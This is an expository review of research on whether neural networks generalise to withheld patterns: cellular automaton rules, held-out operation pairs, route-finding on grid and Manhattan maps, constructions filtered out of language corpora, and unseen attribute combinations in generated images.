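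Gray checked this on full-size rows with a solver for equations between bits. A row had 12.5 withheld cells on average. With one time step, no equations involved the withheld cells, so the solver could determine none of them. With two steps, there were about 31 equations, which determined all the withheld cells in every sample. The solver assumes the XOR rule. A learner that doesn't know the rule could still find the answer if it assumed that the same table applies to every cell at every step, because only two tables would fit the visible entries and the second step would rule out one of them.

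The training method gives the network access to this evidence. The network predicts four rows in succession, using each predicted row as the input for the next. A wrong value in a withheld cell is not penalised directly, but it causes errors one step later in cells that do receive feedback. In the main version, the network passes on its probabilities without rounding them, so the training algorithm can trace a later error back to the earlier prediction. In another version, the network first rounds them to 0 or 1, so the training signal is only approximate.

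### How often the networks recover the entry

For each of Rule 150's eight entries, Gray trained ten networks with that entry withheld. A run counts as a success if the network gets at least 70% of the withheld cells right. After 50 epochs (passes through the training set), 8 of the 80 runs had succeeded, all with one of the same two entries withheld. Gray then trained networks for 220 epochs with each of the other six withheld, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. For four of these entries, all ten runs succeeded. For the other two, three runs succeeded for 000 and four for 111, in the usual numbering.

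The missing entry is a single bit, so a network that settled on an answer at random would be right in half of its runs. The early rate of 8 in 80 is far below that, and the later rate of 47 in 60 is well above it. The low early rate suggests that the networks first gave the answer implied by similar patterns. The timing also fits the idea that the networks learned the missing entry from later errors. Accuracy on withheld cells stayed near zero until accuracy on the other cells passed about 85%, then rose sharply. Before that point, most later errors would have had causes other than the missing entry.

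Gray reports that some networks learned a different rule that fit the feedback on two of the entries. Passing probabilities from one step to the next would allow one such solution. A network could give every withheld cell a probability of 0.3, which is scored as 0, and then treat 0.3 as a 1 in the next step. All the cells with feedback would be correct, even though the network's answers for the withheld cells were wrong.

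A wider automaton, which Gray calls Rule D, uses five cells for each update and therefore has 32 entries. With eight of them withheld, the training method made a large difference:

| Training | Mean accuracy on withheld cells | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, probabilities passed on | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounded values passed on | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

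Similarity between entries seems to have contributed little to the accuracy on Rule D, because the single-step networks had the same 24 visible entries and did barely better than always giving the same answer. But the proof about similarity doesn't cover Rule D, so some of the accuracy could still come from similar entries.

Multi-step training worked in all ten runs with 14 of the 32 entries withheld, but in none with 16. Rule D combines XOR with AND and OR, so a solver for XOR equations can't show whether training failed with 16 withheld because the data no longer determined the entries or because training didn't find them. A convolutional network recovered the entries with 100% accuracy. It applies the same local computation to every cell, which builds in the assumption of a single table.

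### Held-out pairs of operations

Gray's second experiment uses held-out combinations and ordinary next-token training. It has seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as bitwise XOR, OR and AND. Each input is five numbers, for example 15, 9, 42, 46 and 17. The network has to find the two operations that turn 15, 9 and 42 into 46, and then apply the second operation to the intermediate result and the last number. 15 XOR 9 is 6, and 6 OR 42 is 46. No other pair of operations fits, so the valid completion is "15 XOR 9 = 6, 6 OR 17 = 23", together with the names of the two operations.

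Gray withheld each of the 49 ordered pairs in turn and trained three networks on the other 48. Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, compared with 88% to 94% on the trained pairs. Kernel ridge regression, the best of the similarity methods, averaged 4.3%.

A simple program did much better than the networks. It estimated a table for each operation from the training examples and then tried every pair. It scored between 99% and 100% on the seven withheld pairs for which Gray lists results. The training examples therefore contained enough information to solve these pairs almost perfectly, but the networks used only part of it. The networks also did worse without the intermediate numbers in their output. For XOR followed by OR, accuracy fell from 73% to 29% when the output only named the operations.

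### Whether indirect evidence counts as going beyond the data

Rows that contain 111 are common in the training data, so the fixed part in the first experiment is in-distribution. Only the answer is withheld, and the later rows imply it. In that sense the network stays within its data, like someone who works out a missing crossword answer from the crossing words. The prompts that break one rule test inductive bias more strictly.

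Gray disputes the narrower claim that Transformers can only interpolate between stored examples. A defender of that claim could reply that the network interpolates in a representation it has learned. In support of this, a random forest can read off the withheld answers after the Transformer's second layer with 94% to 100% accuracy. Gray responds that constructing such a representation already requires the answer. That is fair, but it also means that the interpolation claim is testable only if one first specifies which features count as similar. Gray's conclusion holds if similarity is measured between the raw bit patterns.

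The evidence comes from one author and from two-layer networks in small, noise-free worlds. The first experiment also relies on training the network on its own earlier predictions, so a wrong guess carries over into later inputs. Language models normally train on the actual preceding text instead. The operator experiment is closer to ordinary practice, but its results are much less complete.

### New maps and longer paths

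A street map can supply valid completions, as an automaton does, because a program can check every turn of a route. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) use maps in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* to separate two kinds of novelty, new places and longer paths. Their maps are grids with some connections blocked. The training map has 2,000 intersections, and the three test maps have 900 to 2,500. The fixed part is a start and a destination, and the completion is a series of compass directions. Any shortest path is valid, and there are often several.

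An eight-layer Transformer was trained first on 10 million random walks and then on shortest paths of up to 20 steps. The random walks covered all the maps, including the test maps, but the shortest paths came only from the training map, so the test maps had familiar layouts but were new for the shortest-path task. After training on the random walks alone, the network always produced legal routes but never a shortest one, so that stage had not taught it the task.

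On the test maps, the network found a shortest path more than 90% of the time for distances within the training range. It could not have copied these paths from its shortest-path examples, because none of them included any intersection on those maps. It may have learned something like "move to an adjacent intersection closer to the destination". In support of this, Tong and colleagues could use the network's internal activity on a new map to identify which of ten ranges the remaining distance fell in, with up to 86% accuracy.

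Success on new maps depended on how much of the training map the examples covered. When the examples used 4% of its intersections, success stayed between 8% and 29%, regardless of how many destinations each start had. At 32% coverage, success reached 91% if each start had enough different destinations. With a small training budget, one solution to each of many questions gave 94% success, while 32 solutions to each of fewer questions gave 82%.

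Longer paths were much harder, on the training map and the test maps alike. To find out why, the researchers split each long path into two halves, each within the training range, and asked the network to solve them separately:

| Share of test paths | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path solved | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Both halves solved separately | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Whole path solved, among those with both halves solved | 0.811 | 0.589 |

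For paths of 31 to 40 steps, the network solved both halves but not the whole in $0.796 \times (1 - 0.589) \approx 33\%$ of cases. These cases make up about 70% of its failures at this length, so difficult segments explain only a minority of the failures.

Tong and colleagues attribute the rest to "recursive instability", meaning that the network cannot reliably apply its learning over many steps. The trouble may instead start at the first step. A network that tracks the remaining distance has not been trained to choose a shortest path with more than 20 steps to go, and splitting the path removes that difficulty too. The figures in the table cannot distinguish between these explanations.

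Success fell with route length even when the researchers accepted any legal route to the destination, not just the shortest. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for correct paths, never exceeded the best result from training on examples. Generating ten routes and keeping the shortest improved success, but success still fell as routes got longer.

Adding a few longer examples to the training data helped far more. For paths of 30 steps, adding examples of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success to nearly 90%. Examples of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and examples of 80 steps made the results worse. This remedy needs little extra data, but it works by bringing the test length inside the training range, so it doesn't show that the network can extrapolate to greater lengths.

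### Forced detours in Manhattan

An earlier test changes the route while the network is producing it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. Both produced valid routes about 99% of the time for pairs of start and destination that were absent from training.

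The researchers then overrode some of the networks' turns, either with a random legal turn or with the legal turn that the network considered least likely. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid at each rate of forced turns:

| Trained on | Forced turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
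| Shortest paths | Least likely | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks | Least likely | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Routes in the shortest-path training set average about 40 symbols. At a rate of 1% per symbol, roughly a third of routes that long would contain a forced turn, and about a third of all the routes failed. A single forced turn therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

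However, a given rate of detours is much further out of distribution for the network trained on shortest paths than for the one trained on random walks. A turn away from the destination takes a route outside anything in the shortest-path data, whereas random walks often contain such turns. The comparison shows that varied training routes make a network more robust to detours, but this difference in familiarity makes it weaker evidence about which network has the better map.

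Vafa and colleagues also tested more directly whether the networks had learned a map. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations. On a measure of this, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations. They concluded that the networks were far from having recovered the real street map.

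Checking only whether a program's moves are legal can be misleading. One example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

### A faithful map and a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reanalysed the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion about its map. They examined the network's internal activity instead of only its routes. They found a distinct internal pattern for nearly every intersection, and for 99.4% of these patterns they could recover exactly the right set of legal moves. To test whether the network also represented streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, supplied a move, and checked which other intersection's pattern grew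 most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct intersection was among the top five for 93.3%.

They trace the illegal moves to the network losing track of its position on this map. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current one is weak, another's can become stronger. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. But if the network confuses its current intersection with a less similar one, it may choose a turn that doesn't exist at its real location. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely, which supports this as a cause.

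The same work changes what the detour test appears to measure. The network made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides when the least likely legal turn was forced 75% of the time. Vafa and colleagues' 49% failure rate at this setting presumably also includes rides that never arrived. A forced turn did not disturb the network's internal activity more than any other turn. But the least likely turn almost always leads away from the destination, so repeated forcing leaves the network far from the destination even after many moves. The position signal is much weaker in such states, which almost never occur in training.

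Beckmann and colleagues found the same problem in the test that compares routes meeting at one intersection. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed, the network placed both routes at the correct shared intersection. Moving the destination further away while keeping the two routes fixed reduced the score from 0.983 to 0.167. The low scores therefore came mainly from difficult continuations rather than from confusion about where the routes met.

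This resembles the result on grid maps, where distance also caused more trouble than a new place. Invalid routes alone are therefore poor evidence that a network has no map. The failures still matter, since a driver given a wrong direction gains nothing from the network's accurate internal map.

### Training on more than the next step

Other follow-ups change the training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a Transformer can look back at any earlier symbol, so ordinary training does not require it to compress the past into a compact summary, such as the current position. They add a second task: a small network must predict the Transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next symbol. They report better results than with ordinary training on tests of world modelling and planning.

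*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applies a related idea to the shortest-path taxi data. Networks trained to predict several turns ahead had more similar internal states for routes with the same possible futures. Adding a constraint that ties predicted states to those computed from the actual future turns also made routes more robust to random detours. As in Gray's automata, multi-step training helped with something that single-step training teaches poorly. However, the detour rate was only 1%, so most routes would have contained at most one forced turn.

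Planetary orbits provide a similar test, with a physical law in place of a map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a Transformer on simulated orbits and then fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational forces. Its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied bore no resemblance to Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* responds that a few simple, general inductive biases are enough for a Transformer to learn the correct law. It also describes a network that instead learned Kepler's account, fitting an ellipse to each orbit without computing forces. Both accounts predict a single planet's path around a star, but only Newton's gives the right path when a second planet pulls on the first.

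## Words and sentence patterns withheld from training text

A tester can also keep a familiar word out of some of the contexts where it belongs, and then ask a model to use it there. Lake and Baroni (2018) did this in *Generalization without Systematicity*, which introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 short commands that a network translates into actions. In its best-known version, the "jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only on its own:

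| | Command | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | jump | JUMP |
| Training | walk twice | WALK WALK |
| Test | jump twice | JUMP JUMP |

The other verbs appear in every combination, so the training data show what "twice" does to them. Even so, the best configuration of the recurrent networks of the time got only 1.2% of the test commands right. The networks scored about 90% when the withheld command was "turn left". Lake and Baroni point out that the action for turning left still occurred in many training outputs, such as the one for "walk left", whereas JUMP never appeared next to another action.

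Later methods reached 99% or more on the jump split. In *Compositional Generalization through Meta Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Lake (2019) trained a network on many versions of the task with the verbs' meanings shuffled. In *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) built a network that treats the verbs as interchangeable. Both methods build in the assumption that whatever applies to one verb also applies to "jump", which the training data leave open.

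COGS, the benchmark with the hedgehog sentences, withholds sentence structures as well as words. In training, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". A test sentence such as "The cake on the table burned" puts one inside the subject. The original networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary held-out sentences and 16% to 35% on the generalisation set, with almost nothing right on the new structures. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a Transformer's score from 35% to 81% mainly by choosing better training settings. Liu, An and colleagues (2021) reached about 98% in *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization* with a model that builds up meanings along a tree. (CFQ, another benchmark from 2020, chooses its splits using a numerical measure of distance between training and test data.)

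### Removing a construction from ordinary text

SCAN and COGS consist of artificial sentences. *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to about three million sentences from English Wikipedia. An automatic parser labelled the grammar of each sentence, and a hand-written rule then deleted every sentence containing a given pattern. One rule removed 18.5% of the corpus by deleting sentences whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, as in "a sketch of lights". It kept sentences with such phrases only in the object, much as COGS does. The rules were designed to delete too many sentences rather than too few.

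The researchers wrote 15 such filters. They cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences, so that a smaller training set could not explain a lower score. They then trained five LSTMs and five Transformers on each corpus, 160 networks in all.

The test uses minimal pairs from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A network should find the grammatical sentence, $s^+$, more probable than the ungrammatical one, $s^-$. The shared opening cancels out of the ratio. With $c$ standing for "A sketch of lights":

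$$\frac{q(s^+)}{q(s^-)} = \frac{q(\text{doesn't} \mid c)\; q(\text{appear} \mid c\ \text{doesn't})}{q(\text{don't} \mid c)\; q(\text{appear} \mid c\ \text{don't})}$$

The opening is fixed, and the network in effect chooses between two completions. A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "lights", would wrongly choose "don't".

The result for each filter is the change in accuracy relative to networks trained on the full corpus:

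| Pattern removed | Test pair | LSTM (points) | Transformer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase in the subject | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | −23.2 | −7.9 |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | −6.9 | −29.3 |
| "She" or "herself" in certain positions | Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all filters | | −5.4 | −4.6 |

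After filtering, the LSTMs averaged 66.7% on the affected pairs and the Transformers 68.8%. Both kept at least three quarters of the margin over chance (50%) that they had before filtering. The Transformers predicted ordinary Wikipedia text better than the LSTMs did but had no significant advantage on the withheld patterns. Better prediction did not bring better extrapolation in the artificial languages either.

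A filter can have an effect even when accuracy does not change. In the "Tara" pairs, accuracy was 100% both before and after filtering, but the average difference in log-probability between the two sentences fell from 8.3 to below 5, which means the networks preferred the correct sentence less strongly. Networks fail to learn some other patterns even from the full corpus, so filtering can't reveal a loss. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of Transformer on the full corpus and found only 31% accuracy on questions like "Should I ever join?".

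### "A beautiful five days"

English usually puts a number before an adjective ("five beautiful days") and doesn't use "a" with a plural noun. The phrase "a beautiful five days" breaks both rules but is acceptable. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied this construction because it is so rare. They found 2,448 examples in the 11.5 million utterances of BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words meant to match the amount of language a person encounters while growing up.

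They trained Transformers with and without these examples, adding other text to keep the total length the same. The test compares each of 2,027 new phrases with four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days".

The versions differ in length and in how common their words are, so raw probabilities would be misleading. Misra and Mahowald instead use the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

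$$\text{SLOR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \log \frac{p_m(C \mid \text{prefix})}{p_u(C)}$$

Here $C$ is the phrase, $|C|$ its length, $p_m$ the probability the model assigns it given the preceding words, and $p_u$ its probability based on word frequencies alone. If a four-word phrase has a probability of $10^{-8}$ under the model and $10^{-12}$ from word frequencies, its SLOR is $\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 10^4 \approx 2.3$. The model's answer counts as correct only if the correct phrase has a higher SLOR than all four faulty versions.

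The Transformers got about 70% of the items right after training on the full corpus and 47% after training with all detected examples removed. Models that use only the previous one or three words scored 0% even with the full corpus. The 47% score is well above chance. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent, but all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model with random scores would rank it first of five in 20% of cases.

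Their detection program might have missed some examples. To check whether this mattered, they replaced 300 known examples with versions in a scrambled word order, imitating a program that had missed 300 phrases of that kind. The results hardly changed. In another control, they replaced all the examples with phrases like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored about 43% on the real construction, which was absent from their training text, and 37% on the scrambled one they were trained on.

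Something else in the corpus must therefore favour the real construction. To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed several kinds of related sentence along with it:

| Also removed | Example | Utterances |
|---|---|---|
| "The" or a similar word before adjective, number and noun | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 |
| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural noun | a few plums | 55,373 |
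| Plural measurements treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | – | 571,874 |

The last three removals lowered the SLOR of the correct phrases the most, and the first had almost no effect. Removing 571,874 random utterances from outside these groups lowered it less, so the loss of text alone can't explain the result. The important sentences show that a plural quantity can behave like a single thing, and that adjectives often follow "a". Removing these related sentences had a much smaller effect when the construction itself stayed in the corpus.

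This part of the study measured only the scores of correct phrases. The faulty versions may also have lost probability, so the figures don't show how often the models would still have chosen correctly. The effect of removing adjectives after "a" also partly reflects local word frequencies, since this was the only removal that clearly affected a model using only the three previous words.

### Grammar without meaning

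*Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to "let alone", an even rarer phrase with fewer than 300 examples in BabyLM. The phrase normally needs a negation, so "Max couldn't lift the red box let alone the blue box" is fine, but "Max could lift the red box let alone the blue box" is not. Both sentences are fine with "and" in place of "let alone". A model is right if changing "couldn't" to "could" lowers the score more for "let alone" than for "and". This must hold with the colours in either order, which puts chance at 25%.

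Two further tests of grammar check that "let alone" can't join two complete clauses and can't appear in sentences beginning "It is the red box...". A test of meaning adds a second sentence. If Max couldn't lift the red box let alone the blue box, the blue box should be the heavier one. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Removed from training | Needs negation | Can't join clauses | Not after "It is..." | Meaning |
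|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 9.3 |
| These and "more than", "less than" | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 11.2 |
| All sentences with "let" | 71.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| All sentences with "alone" | 85.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

Models trained on text without "let alone" and its closest relatives still learned the phrase's grammar, though imperfectly. They also penalised one acceptable use of it in 58% of cases, where a model with human-like judgement should do so in about 25%.

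Models lost most of their ability to handle the phrase "let alone" when either "let" or "alone" was removed entirely from the training text. Scivetti and colleagues conclude that the models learn something about the phrase from other uses of its two words. But if a model has never trained on "let", every test sentence contains a symbol unknown to it, which could be enough to cause the loss. Invented words create the same difficulty in COGS.

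The models did not learn the meaning of "let alone" even from the full corpus. A model that responded to particular colours would get one order right and the other wrong, and so fail nearly every item. A score below 25% therefore doesn't imply that the models understood the phrase backwards. GPT-4.1, a much larger deployed model, scored 94% on a version of the test posed as a question, but it had almost certainly read the phrase many more times.

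### What a child might not hear

Linguists have long been interested in such experiments because of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which holds that children learn some rules for which they hear almost no direct evidence, so they must be born with knowledge that guides them. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested four such rules on corpora of 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, after removing the direct evidence. One rule concerns questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", where "will" belongs with "leave" rather than the nearer verb.

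Transformers scored above chance on all four rules, even when trained on 10 million words. Putting the direct evidence back had no consistent effect, perhaps because it made up less than 0.3% of the sentences. However, some of these scores are poor evidence that the Transformers learned a grammatical rule. On questions, the Transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55.7%, while a model that uses only the previous four words scored 60.7%. On a rule about "wanna", the two scored almost the same (77.7% and 77.4%). The Transformers did clearly better only on the other two rules, which concern reflexive pronouns and the positions from which a question word can move.

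All these experiments test what allows a model to extend a pattern. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) uses the same kind of removal to test what stops a model from extending one too far.

### How new is a withheld pattern?

The main objection to filtered-corpus tests is that related sentences left in the corpus may make the withheld pattern less novel than it looks. A sentence can be new as a whole while its parts are familiar. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) compared generated text with the training corpus. In 74% of the sentences from one model, Transformer-XL, the overall grammatical structure matched no training sentence. Yet only 2% to 3% of the word pairs produced by models trained on the same corpus were new, compared with 6% in text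 written by people.

Some filters also leave in phrases very similar to the ones they remove. Patil and colleagues' filter for "this sketch" and "these sketches" deletes only the nouns that appear in the test. "Those products" stays in the corpus, so the training text still contains examples of the number agreement rule, and only its application to "sketch" is new.

Dai and colleagues looked for the related sentences without deciding in advance what they should be. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sentence were missing:

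$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $f$ is the model's loss on a set of minimal pairs, $\hat\theta$ is its trained parameters, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the parameters it would have if trained without sentence $i$, one of $N$ training sentences. The gradient vectors $g_i$ and $q$ describe how the loss on sentence $i$ and $f$, respectively, respond to small changes in the parameters, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. A large positive score means that removing the sentence should make the model worse on the pairs. The researchers approximated $H^{-1}$, which is too large to compute exactly, and adjusted the scores so that sentences with very large gradients would not dominate.

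For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 patterns, they set aside the sentences that the filter would catch and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They deleted these, retrained the model and tested it on pairs not used in the selection. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words.

Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for every pattern in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the pattern, as deleting a pattern's own related sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for deleting another pattern's.

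Many of the deleted sentences resemble the test sentences in structure. One pair tests whether a model continues "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate" with "themselves" or "itself". An influential training sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and a matching pronoun but no clause between them. Shared vocabulary mattered less, since deleting the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words did less damage.

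These results support the objection's factual claim that models learn withheld patterns from related sentences. They also count against the idea that the models merely recognise stored examples. A sentence about ESPN doesn't contain the answer to a question about patients and couches, so a model can use it only by treating the two sentences as instances of one rule. Similarly, in Gray's automata, the training data determined the withheld entry indirectly.

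However, Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the corpus, so their experiment shows that related sentences contribute to learning, but not how well a model would do with neither kind of sentence. Misra and Mahowald removed both kinds, but only for one construction. The 12-point figure is also a median over very different cases, and the largest losses were mostly on patterns that the models had barely learned to begin with.

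*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) reports a less favourable result from a different design. Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training text. The direct evidence had the form "[word] loves herself", while the indirect evidence placed other words between the invented word and "loves", as in "[word] helping the child loves herself". Models learned how to use the new word from the direct sentences but not from the indirect ones. The test is probably harder than one with familiar words, because the model has to learn a new word as well as apply a rule to it.

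Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, filtered much larger corpora, of up to 5.6 billion tokens. At the two largest sizes, filtering reduced accuracy to chance or below for three of four grammatical patterns. Accuracy on sentences with "anymore" and similar words, for example, fell from 86% to 54%. These results differ from those of Patil and colleagues, probably because the filters removed different amounts of related evidence. Patil and colleagues deleted "ever" after "only" and left it after "not", while the later study treated all permitted uses of such words as one pattern. A larger corpus therefore does not guarantee that enough related evidence will remain after filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues had also chosen patterns that should depend on specific examples, and they trained each model only once.

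### Rare patterns without retraining

Training a new model for every pattern takes a lot of compute. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) instead tested 16 existing models on words that were rare in their training data, which was 10 or 100 million words of BabyLM text. They counted how often each noun and verb occurred in this text, then had a large language model, Llama 3.1, write sentences with these words. A program swapped words between the sentences. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". The tested model should give the original sentences higher probabilities.

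A word that occurs once may appear in a sentence that reveals nothing about its meaning. To exclude such cases, the researchers replaced the rare word with "blick", showed Llama one training sentence containing it, and asked which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept only the items that Llama could solve. Guo and Liu removed cellular automaton sequences with missing evidence for the same reason.

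For models trained on 10 million words, accuracy on word meaning was 32 points lower for rare words than for frequent ones. The gap was 13 points on grammatical agreement. Differences between models were much larger for rare words, so a benchmark of common words can make two models look more alike than they are. But rare words differ from common ones in more than frequency. They may be longer or have more specialised meanings. Filtering the training corpus avoids this problem because it changes how often the same word appears.

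The difficulty in *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) is that sentences with the same form can have different meanings. "He kicked the ball into the net" and "He liked the path into the woods" both have a verb, a noun and a phrase with "into", but only the first describes something being moved. On sentences with identical syntax but different meanings, the performance of leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, fell by more than 40%. People can tell such sentences apart, so the drop suggests that the models relied too much on form. The result is weak evidence about what was absent from their training, or about the stronger models that have appeared since.

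### Filling in around fixed fragments

The tests on ordinary text so far compare prewritten sentences. Qian and Levy (2022), in *Flexible Generation from Fragmentary Linguistic Input*, had people and models write the missing text. One task was to complete "____ published won ____." Many English speakers find this hard at first, but "The book she published won a prize" works. Another was "The paintings that the artist gave to ____ is ____." The plural "paintings" can't be the subject of "is", so the writer must add another subject, as in "The paintings that the artist gave to the museum are lovely, and one is priceless."

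A model that writes from left to right can't directly use later words. Three of the models therefore learned the task from newspaper sentences with random gaps. A fourth, GibbsComplete, combined two existing models without training on the task. It estimated how many words were missing, repeatedly replaced words in the gaps with ones that fit the text on both sides, and then ranked 1,000 candidates by fluency.

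Qian and Levy designed 26 types of fragment, each requiring a particular grammatical structure. A parser analysed every completion, and a program checked whether it contained the required structure. People did at least as well as every model. Their advantage was statistically significant over all models except two, versions of the language models T5 and BART trained to fill gaps. GibbsComplete did about as well as these two, so this level of performance did not require training specifically on gaps.

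The required structures cover only some of those that English grammar allows. For "published won", the program looks for "published" inside a clause that modifies the subject. "What she published won a prize" is a valid sentence, but it has no noun for the clause to modify, so a strict check could reject it. A manual review of a sample found the automatic scoring highly accurate, which suggests such cases were uncommon. The fragments are unusual, but the researchers did not remove similar sentences from the training data. The scores therefore measure how well models handle difficult constraints, and only indirectly how far they generalise beyond their training.

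## Unseen combinations of attributes in generated images

In the usual constrained-completion test for image generators, researchers choose a few attributes, such as shape, colour and size. They usually make the training images with a program, so they know the attributes of every image. They leave out some combinations, train the model on the remaining images and their labels, and then give it the label of a missing combination to see whether it can generate a matching image.

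Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, designed a small version that later studies reuse. Each image shows one object, which is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set has four of the eight combinations:

| Combination | In training? | Attributes that differ from the nearest training combination |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle, large red triangle, small red circle, large blue circle | Yes | 0 |
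| Small red triangle, large blue triangle, small blue circle | No | 1 |
| Small blue triangle | No | 2 |

A one-step combination differs from the nearest training combination in one attribute, and a two-step combination differs in two. The chance baseline is 12.5% (½ × ½ × ½), and the copying baseline is 0%, as it is for the blue bus.

### How classifiers score the pictures

Okawa and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, for each attribute and multiplied the three probes' probabilities for the requested values. They trained the probes on the generator's own training images, so the probes had not been trained on small blue triangles either. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* avoids this problem by training its probes on all eight combinations. It counts a picture as correct if every probe ranks the requested value highest.

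The same paper measures how much damage such probes overlook. With a quarter of each test image covered, the probes still identified all three attributes correctly 91.5% of the time. Cutting each image into four patches and shuffling the patches reduced this to 18.5%. The colour probe made no errors even on images so blurred that the shape probe was always wrong. A high score therefore shows that the requested attributes are recognisable, but the image may still be badly drawn.

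In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report that their classifiers are more than 99.9% accurate on rendered scenes. No prompt specifies more than ten objects, but the generators often produce too many, so the counting classifier can output any number up to 20. A classifier limited to ten would have had to label an image of 13 spheres as ten or fewer, and some failures would have counted as successes.

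### How many combinations a generator needs to see

Zhao and colleagues trained older generators, GANs and variational autoencoders, without labels. They could not request a particular combination, so they recorded which combinations the generators produced. In one dataset, each image shows three handwritten digits, which makes 1,000 possible combinations from 000 to 999. Generators trained on 10 to 20 combinations reproduced them almost exactly and produced little else. Those trained on about 100 also produced many new ones. In a similar test with coloured discs, larger networks behaved the same way.

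The number of training combinations matters, perhaps because only a larger set gives much evidence that the digits vary independently. With 10 three-digit training numbers, each digit appears about once in each position, so the first digit practically determines the other two. With 100, each digit appears about ten times in each position, usually next to different digits.

The share of combinations in the training set seems to matter less. In scenes with two objects, Zhao and colleagues showed one pair of shapes in only some of the colour pairs. With four shape pairs and four colour pairs, the training set had 13 of the 16 combinations, and the generator only occasionally drew the restricted shapes in new colours. With nine of each, the training set had 74 of the 81 combinations, and the generator drew the restricted shapes in all colours about equally often. Both training sets contained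 more than four fifths of the possible combinations, so the share alone doesn't explain the difference.

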